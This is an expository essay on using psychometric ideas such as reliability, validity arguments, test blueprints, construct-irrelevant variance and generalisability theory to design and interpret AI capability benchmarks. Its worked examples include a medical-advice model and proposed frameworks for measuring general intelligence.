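# Psychometric design principles for valid tests of AI capabilities

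## From a test score to a claim about ability

Psychometrics is the science of measuring knowledge, abilities and attitudes with tests. Its basic difficulty is that examiners cannot observe an ability directly and must infer it from answers. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence now make the same kind of inference. They run a model on a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and take the result as evidence that the model can reason or practise medicine. Some of these inferences have legal weight. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which AI models pose a systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

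### A small sample of a large domain

Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, explains the logic of testing with an imaginary magazine whose publisher wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words for anyone to check them all, so the publisher tests each applicant on 40. Words of middling difficulty, such as *feckless*, separate the applicants. Very rare words such as *vilipend* would give everybody a score near zero, and easy words such as *carpet* would give everybody full marks, so neither kind would show who has the larger vocabulary. The publisher cares about the 40 words only as a sample of the thousands that the test leaves out, so the score is useful only to the extent that the sample represents those words well.

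Each of the 40 words is an *item*, meaning one question or task with its scoring rule. The *domain* is all the tasks to which the tester wants the conclusion to apply, here all the words that an intern might need. The *construct* is the ability itself, here strength of vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". When we say that somebody has the attribute, we predict that they will probably act in a certain way in a certain situation. Domain and construct are easy to confuse, but a tester with unlimited time could in principle work through every task in the domain, whereas the construct is a supposed explanation of why somebody does well on those tasks.

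The makers of an AI benchmark work much as the publisher does. They pick a subject, write or collect items, and give each a reference answer or, for open-ended work, a marking scheme. They then put the items to a model under fixed instructions, and a program, a human marker or a second model compares each response with the reference. The usual score is the share of correct answers, so a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad scores 75%, in an example from Salaudeen and colleagues. That score describes one occasion, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists the details a reader needs to identify it: the exact build of the model, the rule that generated the items, the prompt, the settings for producing text, any tools the model could use, the scorer and the date.

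Salaudeen and colleagues then consider two conclusions that someone might draw from a system's success on olympiad problems. The first is that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions. This is a small inference, because the two kinds of problem share many techniques and a tester can measure performance on the textbook questions directly. The second is that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. This is a claim about a construct that includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems provide little evidence about either.

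### Reliability without validity

Suppose a second tester copies the magazine's vocabulary test but replaces *feckless* with *parsimonious*, an equally hard word. Over many applicants the average stays the same, but those who know only one of the two words gain or lose a point. Koretz calls this kind of inconsistency measurement error, and a bad night's sleep or an inconsistent marker can also cause it. *Reliability* is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the tester repeated the measurement. Language models' answers can vary too. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that just reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire could substantially change a model's answers.

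Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores, across test-takers, that comes from variance in their true scores:

ρ = variance of T / variance of X

If errors are independent of true scores and vary as much as they do, ρ is 0.5. The name "true score" is misleading, because T is only the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same procedure. Anything that pushes a score the same way every time becomes part of T and counts as signal in the formula, as with Koretz's example of a scale that consistently reads too high.

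In an extreme hypothetical case, the correct option on a multiple-choice medical exam happens to be the longest one in every version of the exam. Ten programs with no medical knowledge take it. Each picks the longest option, and they differ only in how long a question they can process before leaving it blank. The best scores 100%, the next 90%, and so on down to 10%. Every version has the same mix of question lengths, so each program gets the same score every time, even on new questions. E is therefore zero for every program and ρ equals 1, the highest possible reliability, but the scores don't measure medical knowledge.

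The exam lacks *validity* for that purpose. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. Reliability is still necessary, because a score that is mostly noise supports no interpretation. But Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency, a form of reliability in which a test's items agree closely, may lower validity. For example, a benchmark maker who removes every item that disagrees with the rest may end up with 40 versions of the same question.

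### Validity belongs to the interpretation

The ten programs' exam scores are an excellent measure of how long a text each program can take in, and they are valid when interpreted that way. The items and scores are the same as before; only the conclusion drawn from them has changed. This is why Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester uses the scores only to predict sweating, they need to report only the correlation and the conditions of the study. Once the tester adds that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they need evidence against rival explanations. The test could instead measure academic ambition, for example, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. Evidence against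 that explanation could be that the scores are unrelated to the students' career aims.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gives another reason to tie validity to the meaning of scores: scores depend on who is answering and in what setting, as well as on the items. Evidence from one group may therefore not hold for another, so an exam that works for medical students still needs separate evidence before its scores can be trusted for a language model.

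The purpose of a test matters as much as the candidate. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, draw an analogy with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors had stopped widely recommending it for screening, because levels often rise without cancer and the results lead to needless biopsies. It was still useful for monitoring the disease in men who had already been treated for it.

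Some theorists would describe that case differently. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. On that view, the blood test result has a sound meaning, but screening is a bad use of it. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to AI evaluation as long as evaluators argue for the meaning and the use separately, as the most widely cited method of validation requires.

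### Kane's chain of inferences

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as checking an argument. The tester writes down every inference that leads from the test-taker's responses to the final conclusion, along with the assumptions behind it, then asks how plausible each one is. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions on a medical exam correctly, and a developer concludes that it can advise patients. The developer needs four premises to support that conclusion.

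The first step, which Kane calls scoring, goes from performance to score. We infer that the 90% is a fair record of what the model did. This inference fails if the answer key contains mistakes or the marking program misreads responses.

The next step is generalisation from the score to the domain of similar tasks. The developer infers that the model would have done about as well on other questions that the examiners could have set in place of these 200. If the questions are a random sample, ordinary statistics give the margin of error. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the model's score over all such questions probably lies between 86% and 94%. Four times as many questions would halve the margin, but would give the developer no more evidence of how the model would perform with real patients.

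Using a model's score on medical exam questions to claim that it will perform well in real use requires extrapolation. A developer who makes this claim must assume that the model will also do well when a worried person describes symptoms in no particular order, leaves out the most important one and offers no list of possible answers.

The fourth premise connects performance in real use to a decision about deployment. Even if the model would give good advice nine times in ten, whether it should advise patients depends on what happens when the advice is bad. A model whose errors are spread over minor ailments and one whose errors are concentrated on chest pain can both give good advice 90% of the time. The decision also depends on what help the patients would otherwise have had and whether a doctor checks the advice.

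The argument depends most on its third premise, extrapolation. Testers can check the first two premises with the exam's own materials, but the third needs observations from outside the exam, which examiners of human doctors have found hard to get. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* (Boulet, 2019) discusses a written exam for osteopathic physicians in the United States. Scores on a related series of medical tests explained up to 68% of the variance in its scores. Boulet suggests that this may count as weak evidence, since people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the same development process produced both. A link to outcomes in practice would be far more persuasive, but it is hard to establish. Candidates who fail do not go on to practise, so researchers cannot compare them with those who pass, and a patient's outcome depends on a whole team.

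An AI developer doesn't face the first of these obstacles, because it can test a low-scoring model on simulated consultations without endangering anybody. But human examiners can rely on evidence that the developer lacks. A doctor who passes the written paper has normally spent years around patients under supervision, and the osteopathic exams that Boulet describes included a separate test of clinical skills. Examiners therefore never had to judge a doctor's ability from the written paper alone, as a developer must with a model that has only an exam score.

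Wang and colleagues hoped that if a system excelled in the constructs a medical assistant needs, such as clinical reasoning and communication, evaluators could confidently predict its performance even on medical tasks that nobody had yet devised. Reynolds is more doubtful and has the stronger argument. Even when the claim that a model can reason is well supported, somebody still has to observe whether the ability persists when a company builds the model into a product, and whether the people reviewing its output catch its mistakes.

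Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination, meaning false or invented content, on the grounds that they drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The premises also have to connect with one another. In an example Reynolds invented, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the examiner supplies the texts, and lawyers reviewing a product's drafts catch 99% of fabricated citations. Both figures may be accurate, but if the product's search misses a decisive precedent on 20% of requests and the review doesn't include a check for missing precedents, a fifth of the finished memos are still defective. Neither study tested the search. The medical argument has the same gap if the exam tested a bare model and patients will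 use an app with its own instructions and search tool.

Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) stress in *The interpretation-use argument* that Kane offered his four steps "as examples and not as a checklist". Designers of language tests routinely add a step called explanation before extrapolation. It consists of evidence that the construct, and not something else, accounts for the score.

### Two threats to the meaning of a score

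Messick holds that two major threats to that explanation are present in every test. One is *construct under-representation*, which means that the test leaves out part of what it claims to measure. For example, each question in a typical medical exam contains a complete case history, but much of the skill of advising patients is finding out what they have not mentioned, so a model that never asked a question could score 100%. Test designers guard against such gaps with a blueprint, a written plan of the content that the items must cover.

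*Construct-irrelevant variance* means score differences caused by something other than the construct. Suppose two models have the same medical knowledge, and the marking program accepts only a single letter as an answer. One model always complies, but the other adds a sentence of explanation on 30 of the 200 questions and gets no credit for them, so it can score up to 15 percentage points lower. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. His example is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading skill that poor readers score too low.

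The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, raises scores. The ten programs that picked the longest option got their scores entirely this way. A musician also benefits from it when a sight-reading test uses a piece they have already practised, and a model whose training data included the exam questions has much the same advantage. Koretz imagines intercepting the magazine's applicants on their way to the test and teaching them the 40 words. Their scores would rise far more than their vocabularies, a problem testers call score inflation.

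Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Likewise, the 15-point gap between the two medical models is measurement error if the construct is medical knowledge. But if a hospital wants a model to fill in records that other software will read, keeping to the format is part of the job, and the gap is a real difference in ability.

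## Defining the capability and covering its content

Whether a formatting mistake should count against a medical model depends on what the tester set out to measure, and test makers try to settle such questions before they write any items. *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) takes its order of work from Messick. The designer first asks what knowledge or skill to assess, then what behaviour would reveal it, and only then what tasks would elicit that behaviour. Someone who turns old exam questions into a benchmark works in the opposite direction, starting with the questions and naming the ability last.

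### From a definition to a blueprint

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can advise patients. A usable definition might be "giving members of the public safe and useful advice about their symptoms in a text conversation". This excludes tasks such as reading scans, and a tester can divide it into parts: knowing medical facts, drawing out what the patient has not mentioned, recognising emergencies, and explaining the advice in plain words. The tester then decides how much each part should count, and the list of parts with their weights is the core of the blueprint.

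*Distribution of Mathematics Questions*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), lists the target share of questions on each topic in the 2024 round of a national test of schoolchildren. In grade 4, the targets were 40% for number, 20% for measurement, 15% each for geometry and algebra, and 10% for data and probability. In grade 8, the target for number was lower, at 20%, and the target for algebra was higher, at 30%. The test came within three percentage points of every target in both grades.

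Setting such weights requires judgment because data alone do not determine them. A panel revising the framework for the same test chose to give more emphasis to number in grade 4 and less to measurement in grade 8 (National Assessment Governing Board [NAGB], 2019). The panel had consulted research on the test's validity and the balance of topics in state tests, but another panel could have weighed that evidence differently.

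Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, recommend that designers set these priorities before they consider practical constraints, such as the time limit or whether a machine can mark the answers. One of their examples is the guidance for the Common Core mathematics standards in American schools, which gave 70% of the weight to the major work of each grade, 20% to supporting topics and 10% to the rest. Setting priorities first matters for AI tests too, because a tester who starts with what a program can mark will leave out the part about drawing out missing information, perhaps without noticing. That part needs a simulated patient and somebody to read the conversation.

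Item specifications add detail to the blueprint by listing what the writers must include in each group of items. For the national mathematics test, draft specifications described by NAGB (2020) required at least a third of the grade 4 number questions to deal with fractions. For the medical test, a specification might require that a quarter of the emergencies involve chest pain, and that in half of those the patient mentions the pain only when asked.

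Mislevy and Haertel's own method, *evidence-centred design*, treats a test from the start as an argument from what someone does in a few situations to what they can do more generally. It has five layers:

1. In domain analysis, designers study how people acquire and use knowledge in the field.
2. In domain modelling, they write out in ordinary prose why certain behaviour would be evidence of the ability.
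3. They turn that argument into technical specifications. A student model lists the abilities to estimate, a task model describes the situations and the form of the response, and an evidence model states how responses become marks and marks become estimates.
4. They write the items and try them out.
5. They give the test and report the scores.

Designers can use a form called a design pattern as a step between the prose argument and the specifications. Mislevy and Haertel show one from BioKIDS, a school science project, for the skill of building a scientific explanation from evidence. Every task made from it must include observations and a claim that explains them, but the amount of help pupils get can vary. The form also has a space for any other knowledge the task requires, such as familiarity with a type of chart. Filling in this space makes writers consider what besides the target skill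 could make a pupil fail, so they can catch construct-irrelevant difficulty before any pupil sees the task.

Evidence-centred design asks for more than the makers of AI benchmarks were already doing. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted it to language models and asked benchmark makers to describe, justify and support with evidence their choices in five modules: the capabilities, the pool of items, the way of prompting or adapting the model, the selection of items, and the scoring. They examined three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found poorly conceptualised capabilities and many design choices with no justification or evidence behind them.

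Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of stereotyping benchmarks, which found that some items were true statements. One item was a sentence stating that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and has a mostly Muslim population. A model may prefer this sentence to an altered version only because the original is true. Asking each item writer why a given answer would be evidence of stereotyping would probably have exposed the problem.

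### Test weight and inference weight

A blueprint states how much each part ought to count. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, provide a way of describing how much it does count. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning anything that affects the score or matters to the conclusion. If the score ζ is some function of performance π₁, π₂ and so on, the *test weight* of element i is

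λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

An element's effect on the score is how far the score moves when performance on that element changes a little and everything else stays the same. Its *inference weight* is how much it matters to the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Suppose the four parts of the medical construct matter equally, but 70 of the 100 questions test facts because fact questions are easy to find. Two models take the test.

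| Part | Inference weight | Test weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical facts | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Drawing out missing information | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Recognising emergencies | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Explaining advice | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Score on the test** | | | **0.75** | **0.63** |
| **Score on the domain** | | | **0.525** | **0.675** |

Model A scores 12 points higher on the test but 15 points lower on the job. This can happen even if every question is sound, and a test with 1,000 questions in the same proportions would produce the same wrong ranking with greater statistical confidence. The two models tie when facts carry half the weight, so model A wins under any blueprint that gives facts more than half.

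If the tester has kept the scores for each part, reweighting them is easy, but it can make the total less precise. With only ten questions on emergencies, the standard error of model A's score on that part is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Giving that part a larger weight raises the standard error of model A's total from about 4 points to about 7. Reweighting cannot help if the test has no questions on emergencies.

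Counting the questions on each topic can also give the wrong test weights. Koretz and Béguin describe a mathematics test in which coordinate geometry had far more weight than the state's standards warranted, because the test's writers often used it incidentally in algebra questions. Similarly, a benchmark that asks questions about long legal documents may give a large test weight to finding a sentence in a long text, even if its blueprint doesn't mention that skill.

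Koretz and Béguin sort the elements into three sets. Some are relevant to the conclusion and appear in the test. Others are relevant but missing, and for any broad domain this set is very large, because a writer can represent most topics in many ways and a test uses only a few. The rest, such as skill with a particular question format, affect the score but have an inference weight of zero. The scheme's obvious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that inference weights are usually vague and hard to express mathematically. The four equal weights in the table are stipulated, and a hospital might reasonably give emergencies half the total.

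Poor weights often do little harm in tests of human pupils. Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the others, so when little depends on the result, Koretz and Béguin expect incomplete sampling to cause mainly measurement error. This protection weakens once teachers prepare pupils for the heavily weighted parts. If model A had scored 0.6 on every part and model B 0.7, A would have ranked below B under any weights. Weights can change the ranking only when each model beats the other on some part, and AI systems' scores often vary widely from part to part.

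### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often AI benchmark developers follow practices like these. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out articles that did not report a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

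Of the 445 articles, 21.8% did not define what their benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the other articles to be contested, as with "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Bean, Hafner and colleagues later wrote more loosely, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition.

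The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks used only convenience samples, meaning data that was readily available. The paper gives 27.0% in one place as the additional share that used such samples in part, and in another as the share that used them at all, so the total is either 27% or about 39%. Bean and colleagues explain the danger with the AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks.

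Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For 81.3%, at least part of the score came from exact matching, which means checking whether an answer is identical to the reference. This fits the suspicion that benchmark makers often choose content because it is easy to mark, although they were not asked about their motives.

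These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some that developers rely on most. The review is still much better evidence than a handful of chosen examples, and almost every article it covered had at least one weakness.

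Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, which they try out on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems in words.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The makers say that it probes informal reasoning through arithmetic problems, but they do not separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only the phenomenon | They gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not |
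| Build a representative set of items | Writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the results; there are no reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers wrote new problems, so this does not apply |
| Prepare for contamination | They held no questions back, and models later did markedly worse on a similar new set |
| Use statistics to compare models | They reported several runs with standard deviations |
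| Analyse the errors | They did not |
| Justify the claim to validity | They compared it with earlier sets of problems, but did not explain how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but that describing it as a test of logical reasoning is problematic. They do not expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but they ask benchmark makers to publish the completed checklist and explain anything they skipped.

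### Two attempts to cover general ability

Most benchmark developers can avoid this problem by making narrower claims. Researchers who want to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot, because breadth is part of what they mean by the term. Two groups have tried to write something like a test blueprint for AGI, both starting from research on human cognition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides these into ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The ten are adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.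 Each counts for 10% of the total score and consists of narrower abilities with their own weights. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, present a framework from Google DeepMind that also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several basic faculties together. The protocol has three stages:

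1. Testers give the system a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile, and there is no total score.

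Both lists have critics. CHC theory does not settle which abilities belong on such a list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory names 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones before building their ten from the rest. They reply that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives one of them, sensory and motor ability, half of the total weight. A system with no body and perfect scores in the other four domains would score 50% under that weighting, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for the missing body.

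The two ten-part lists also disagree. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Metacognition is one of their faculties but is not an entry on the other list. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues also treat social ability as a whole faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several abilities and give the understanding of other people's beliefs 2% of the total.

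Still, fixing a list of domains in advance has an advantage, whatever is on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the Hendrycks definition with preventing developers from declaring success on only the domains where their systems do well, because nobody can narrow the ten domains after seeing the results without openly revising them. The same paper criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

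The weights are harder to defend than the list. Planning is worth 1% of the Hendrycks total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and transcribing speech is worth 4%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights at the top level. Scoring 0% on speed lowers the total as much as scoring 0% on storing new memories, although the first failure makes a system slow and the second means it lacks something that general intelligence requires. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores at all, because strength in one domain can then hide a complete absence of ability in another.

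Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth. They also give the most damaging example, a system that scores 90% in total but has a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

GPT-5's total depends heavily on the weights given to the ten abilities. Its published profile gives it 9 or 10 points out of 10 for knowledge, for reading and writing, and for mathematics, but 0 for storing memories. Doubling the weight of those three abilities would raise its total from 57% to about 66%, while doubling the weight of the three kinds of memory would lower it to 50%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights could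 put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 is therefore much better supported than the claim that it had come 57% of the way to AGI.

Burnell and colleagues report a profile, so they do not have to weight the ten faculties against one another. But they still have to weight the tasks they combine into each faculty's score. If most of the memory tasks test knowledge of facts, a system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation can score well on memory. Anybody who uses the profile to decide whether a system counts as AGI also needs a rule for combining the faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. This standard is stricter than that description suggests, because most people fall below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024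 would be above the median on all ten.

Burnell and colleagues' framework is also further from being a working test. They report large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition), and say that researchers have not yet shown how weakness in a faculty affects real-world performance. They present the taxonomy as a starting point and say that developers must still test a system on the work it will do.

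Hendrycks and colleagues address coverage differently. Their definition specifies tasks, and they treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a system can do a task. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated but makes scores less reliable, because two graders may choose different tests and reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

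### Can a finite test cover general ability?

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) doubts that testers can cover general ability by adding more tasks, because users can combine tasks without limit. His example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Each way tasks can vary is a dimension, and the number of items needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten levels per dimension, three dimensions give 1,000 combinations and ten dimensions give 10 billion. A model that answered one question a second would need more than 300 years to try all 10 billion.

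A tester who wants only an average score does not need to try every possible task. The standard error of a score from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks is at most 1.6 percentage points, whether the tasks vary in three ways or in 300. A finite test can therefore measure average performance over an enormous domain, as long as the tester can draw tasks from it at random. This is roughly possible for grade 4 mathematics, because a panel has written down what the subject includes and how much each part counts. Testers of general ability have no agreed list to draw from, and the disputes over the two ten-part schemes suggest that they won't have one soon.

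Even a random sample of tasks can miss the most important failures. If a model succeeds on all 1,000 sampled tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures per million requests. All of those failures could come from one kind of request that the sample never included. Burden imagines a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Its average performance might be excellent, but nobody could predict how it would do in its next game.

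Burden proposes instead to measure capabilities through task demands. In a test of maze solving, the tester would vary the size of the maze and report the largest size that the system can reliably solve, rather than the percentage of mazes solved. Adding a hundred easy mazes to the test would not change that figure, and the tester could use it to predict performance on untried mazes. With ten demands at ten levels each, varying one demand at a time takes only 100 settings, while testing every combination would take 10 billion.

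Testing demands separately, rather than in every combination, assumes that a system that copes with large mazes and with moving walls will also cope with large mazes that have moving walls, or at least fail in a way that the separate results predict. Testers of schoolchildren make a similar assumption when they let a few topics stand for a whole subject, but they have long experience of how children's performance on those topics correlates. Bean and Hafner point out that any benchmark of practical size has to test some kinds of generalisation and take others for granted. A finite set of items can therefore support a claim about general ability only with a theory of how performance on one task relates to performance on another. For AI systems that theory is still weak, and separate tests of each ability cannot check it.

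## Tasks that combine several abilities

The most direct way to find out how abilities work together is to set *integrated tasks*, which a test-taker can complete only by using several abilities together. Language examiners made the format familiar. From 2005, the TOEFL, an English exam for university applicants, asked candidates to read a short passage, listen to part of a lecture that usually disputed it, and then explain in writing how the two were related. A candidate who read well but could not follow the lecture could write only about the passage.

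A tester can check such a task by taking one part away. If candidates who never hear the lecture still write passing essays, perhaps because the flaws in the passage are easy to guess, the task measures reading and writing but not listening.

Almost any task uses several abilities if one defines abilities narrowly enough. Even a multiple-choice question about medicine requires reading. Whether a task counts as integrated therefore depends on which abilities the tester's definition lists.

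### Long, hard and realistic tasks

Integrated tasks are often long, hard and realistic, but a task can have any of these properties without combining abilities. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

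Neither difficulty nor realism determines how many abilities a task combines. Defining *vilipend* is hard for most people but requires only vocabulary. Telling a hotel guest in their own language which bus on a printed timetable will get them to the airport is easier, yet it requires reading, arithmetic and speech. Copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet is real work that requires little besides accurate reading. The TOEFL essay combines three abilities, even though no job involves writing one.

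A model may do badly on long, realistic projects for reasons other than a failure to combine abilities. It may lose track of long texts or lack one of the required skills.

### Do separate scores predict combined performance?

Suppose giving medical advice has four parts, from knowing medical facts to explaining the advice, and a model scores 90% on a separate test of each. A consultation goes well only if all four parts go well. If failures on the four parts are independent, about 66% of consultations (0.9⁴) go well. The figure is 90% if the model fails at all four parts with the same tenth of patients, and 60% if it never fails at more than one part with the same patient. The four scores are consistent with any of these figures.

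The true figure could be below 60%, because the model must also decide when to stop asking questions and send the patient to hospital, and none of the four tests covers that decision. It could be above 90% if one ability makes up for another. For example, a model that fails to recall a warning sign may still detect the danger by asking good questions.

School reformers in the United States took up the same problem around 1990. They wanted tests in which pupils applied what they knew to new problems, and hoped teaching would change to match. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) describes such a *performance assessment* as a concrete task with a goal, for which an expert marks both the pupil's method and the result.

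In one of their studies, 186 pupils aged about 10 to 12 did two science tasks. For Electric Mysteries, they used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six black boxes. For Bugs, they ran experiments to find out whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones. The researchers measured each task in four ways: an observer watched the pupil, a marker read the pupil's notebook, the pupil did a computer simulation, and the pupil answered short questions about planning, analysing and interpreting the task. The short questions are the closest to separate component tests.

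Pupils averaged 3.35 out of six points when observed and 1.85 on the short questions. Scores from observers and notebooks agreed well, with correlations of 0.84 for Electric Mysteries and 0.71 for Bugs, but both had only low to moderate correlations with the other two methods. The average correlation across all pairs of methods was 0.42. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that the methods do not converge, which would mean that short questions are a poor substitute for watching somebody do the work. But two tasks is a small sample, which lowers correlations even between methods that measure the same thing.

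### How many tasks are enough?

To separate these explanations, Shavelson and colleagues use *generalisability theory*, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Two of the sources matter most here. The first, σ²_p, is the variance between test-takers in the average score that each would get over every task in the domain. The other, σ²_pt, is the variance that arises because some test-takers do better on one task and others on another. (When everybody attempts each task only once, σ²_pt also includes random error.) For a test of n tasks, the generalisability coefficient is

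σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pt / n)

This is a kind of reliability. It is close to 1 when the test ranks people in almost the same order as a test of the whole domain would, and close to 0 when the ranking depends mostly on which tasks the tester happened to choose.

If σ²_p is 1 and σ²_pt is 4, a single task gives a coefficient of 0.2 and ten tasks give 0.71. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 tasks, and reaching 0.9 takes 36. Adding 20 words to a vocabulary test lengthens it by a few minutes, but 20 additional integrated tasks might take a candidate several days.

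A ratio of four to one is realistic. The five groups in the table include 150 Marine Corps riflemen, who did 35 jobs such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, and 26 Navy machinist's mates, who did 11 jobs in a ship's engine room.

| Group tested | Share of variance from person–task interaction | Coefficient with one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science study | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
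| Pupils, mathematics study | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

(The figures for the riflemen are not quite consistent, since a coefficient of 0.12 implies about 29 tasks.) For the California assessment, where each task took 15 minutes, Shavelson and colleagues estimate that each pupil would need 2.5 hours of testing. They reject making the tasks more alike, because similar tasks would represent the domain less well. Which pupils succeeded varied greatly even across the six mystery boxes, which were nearly the same task.

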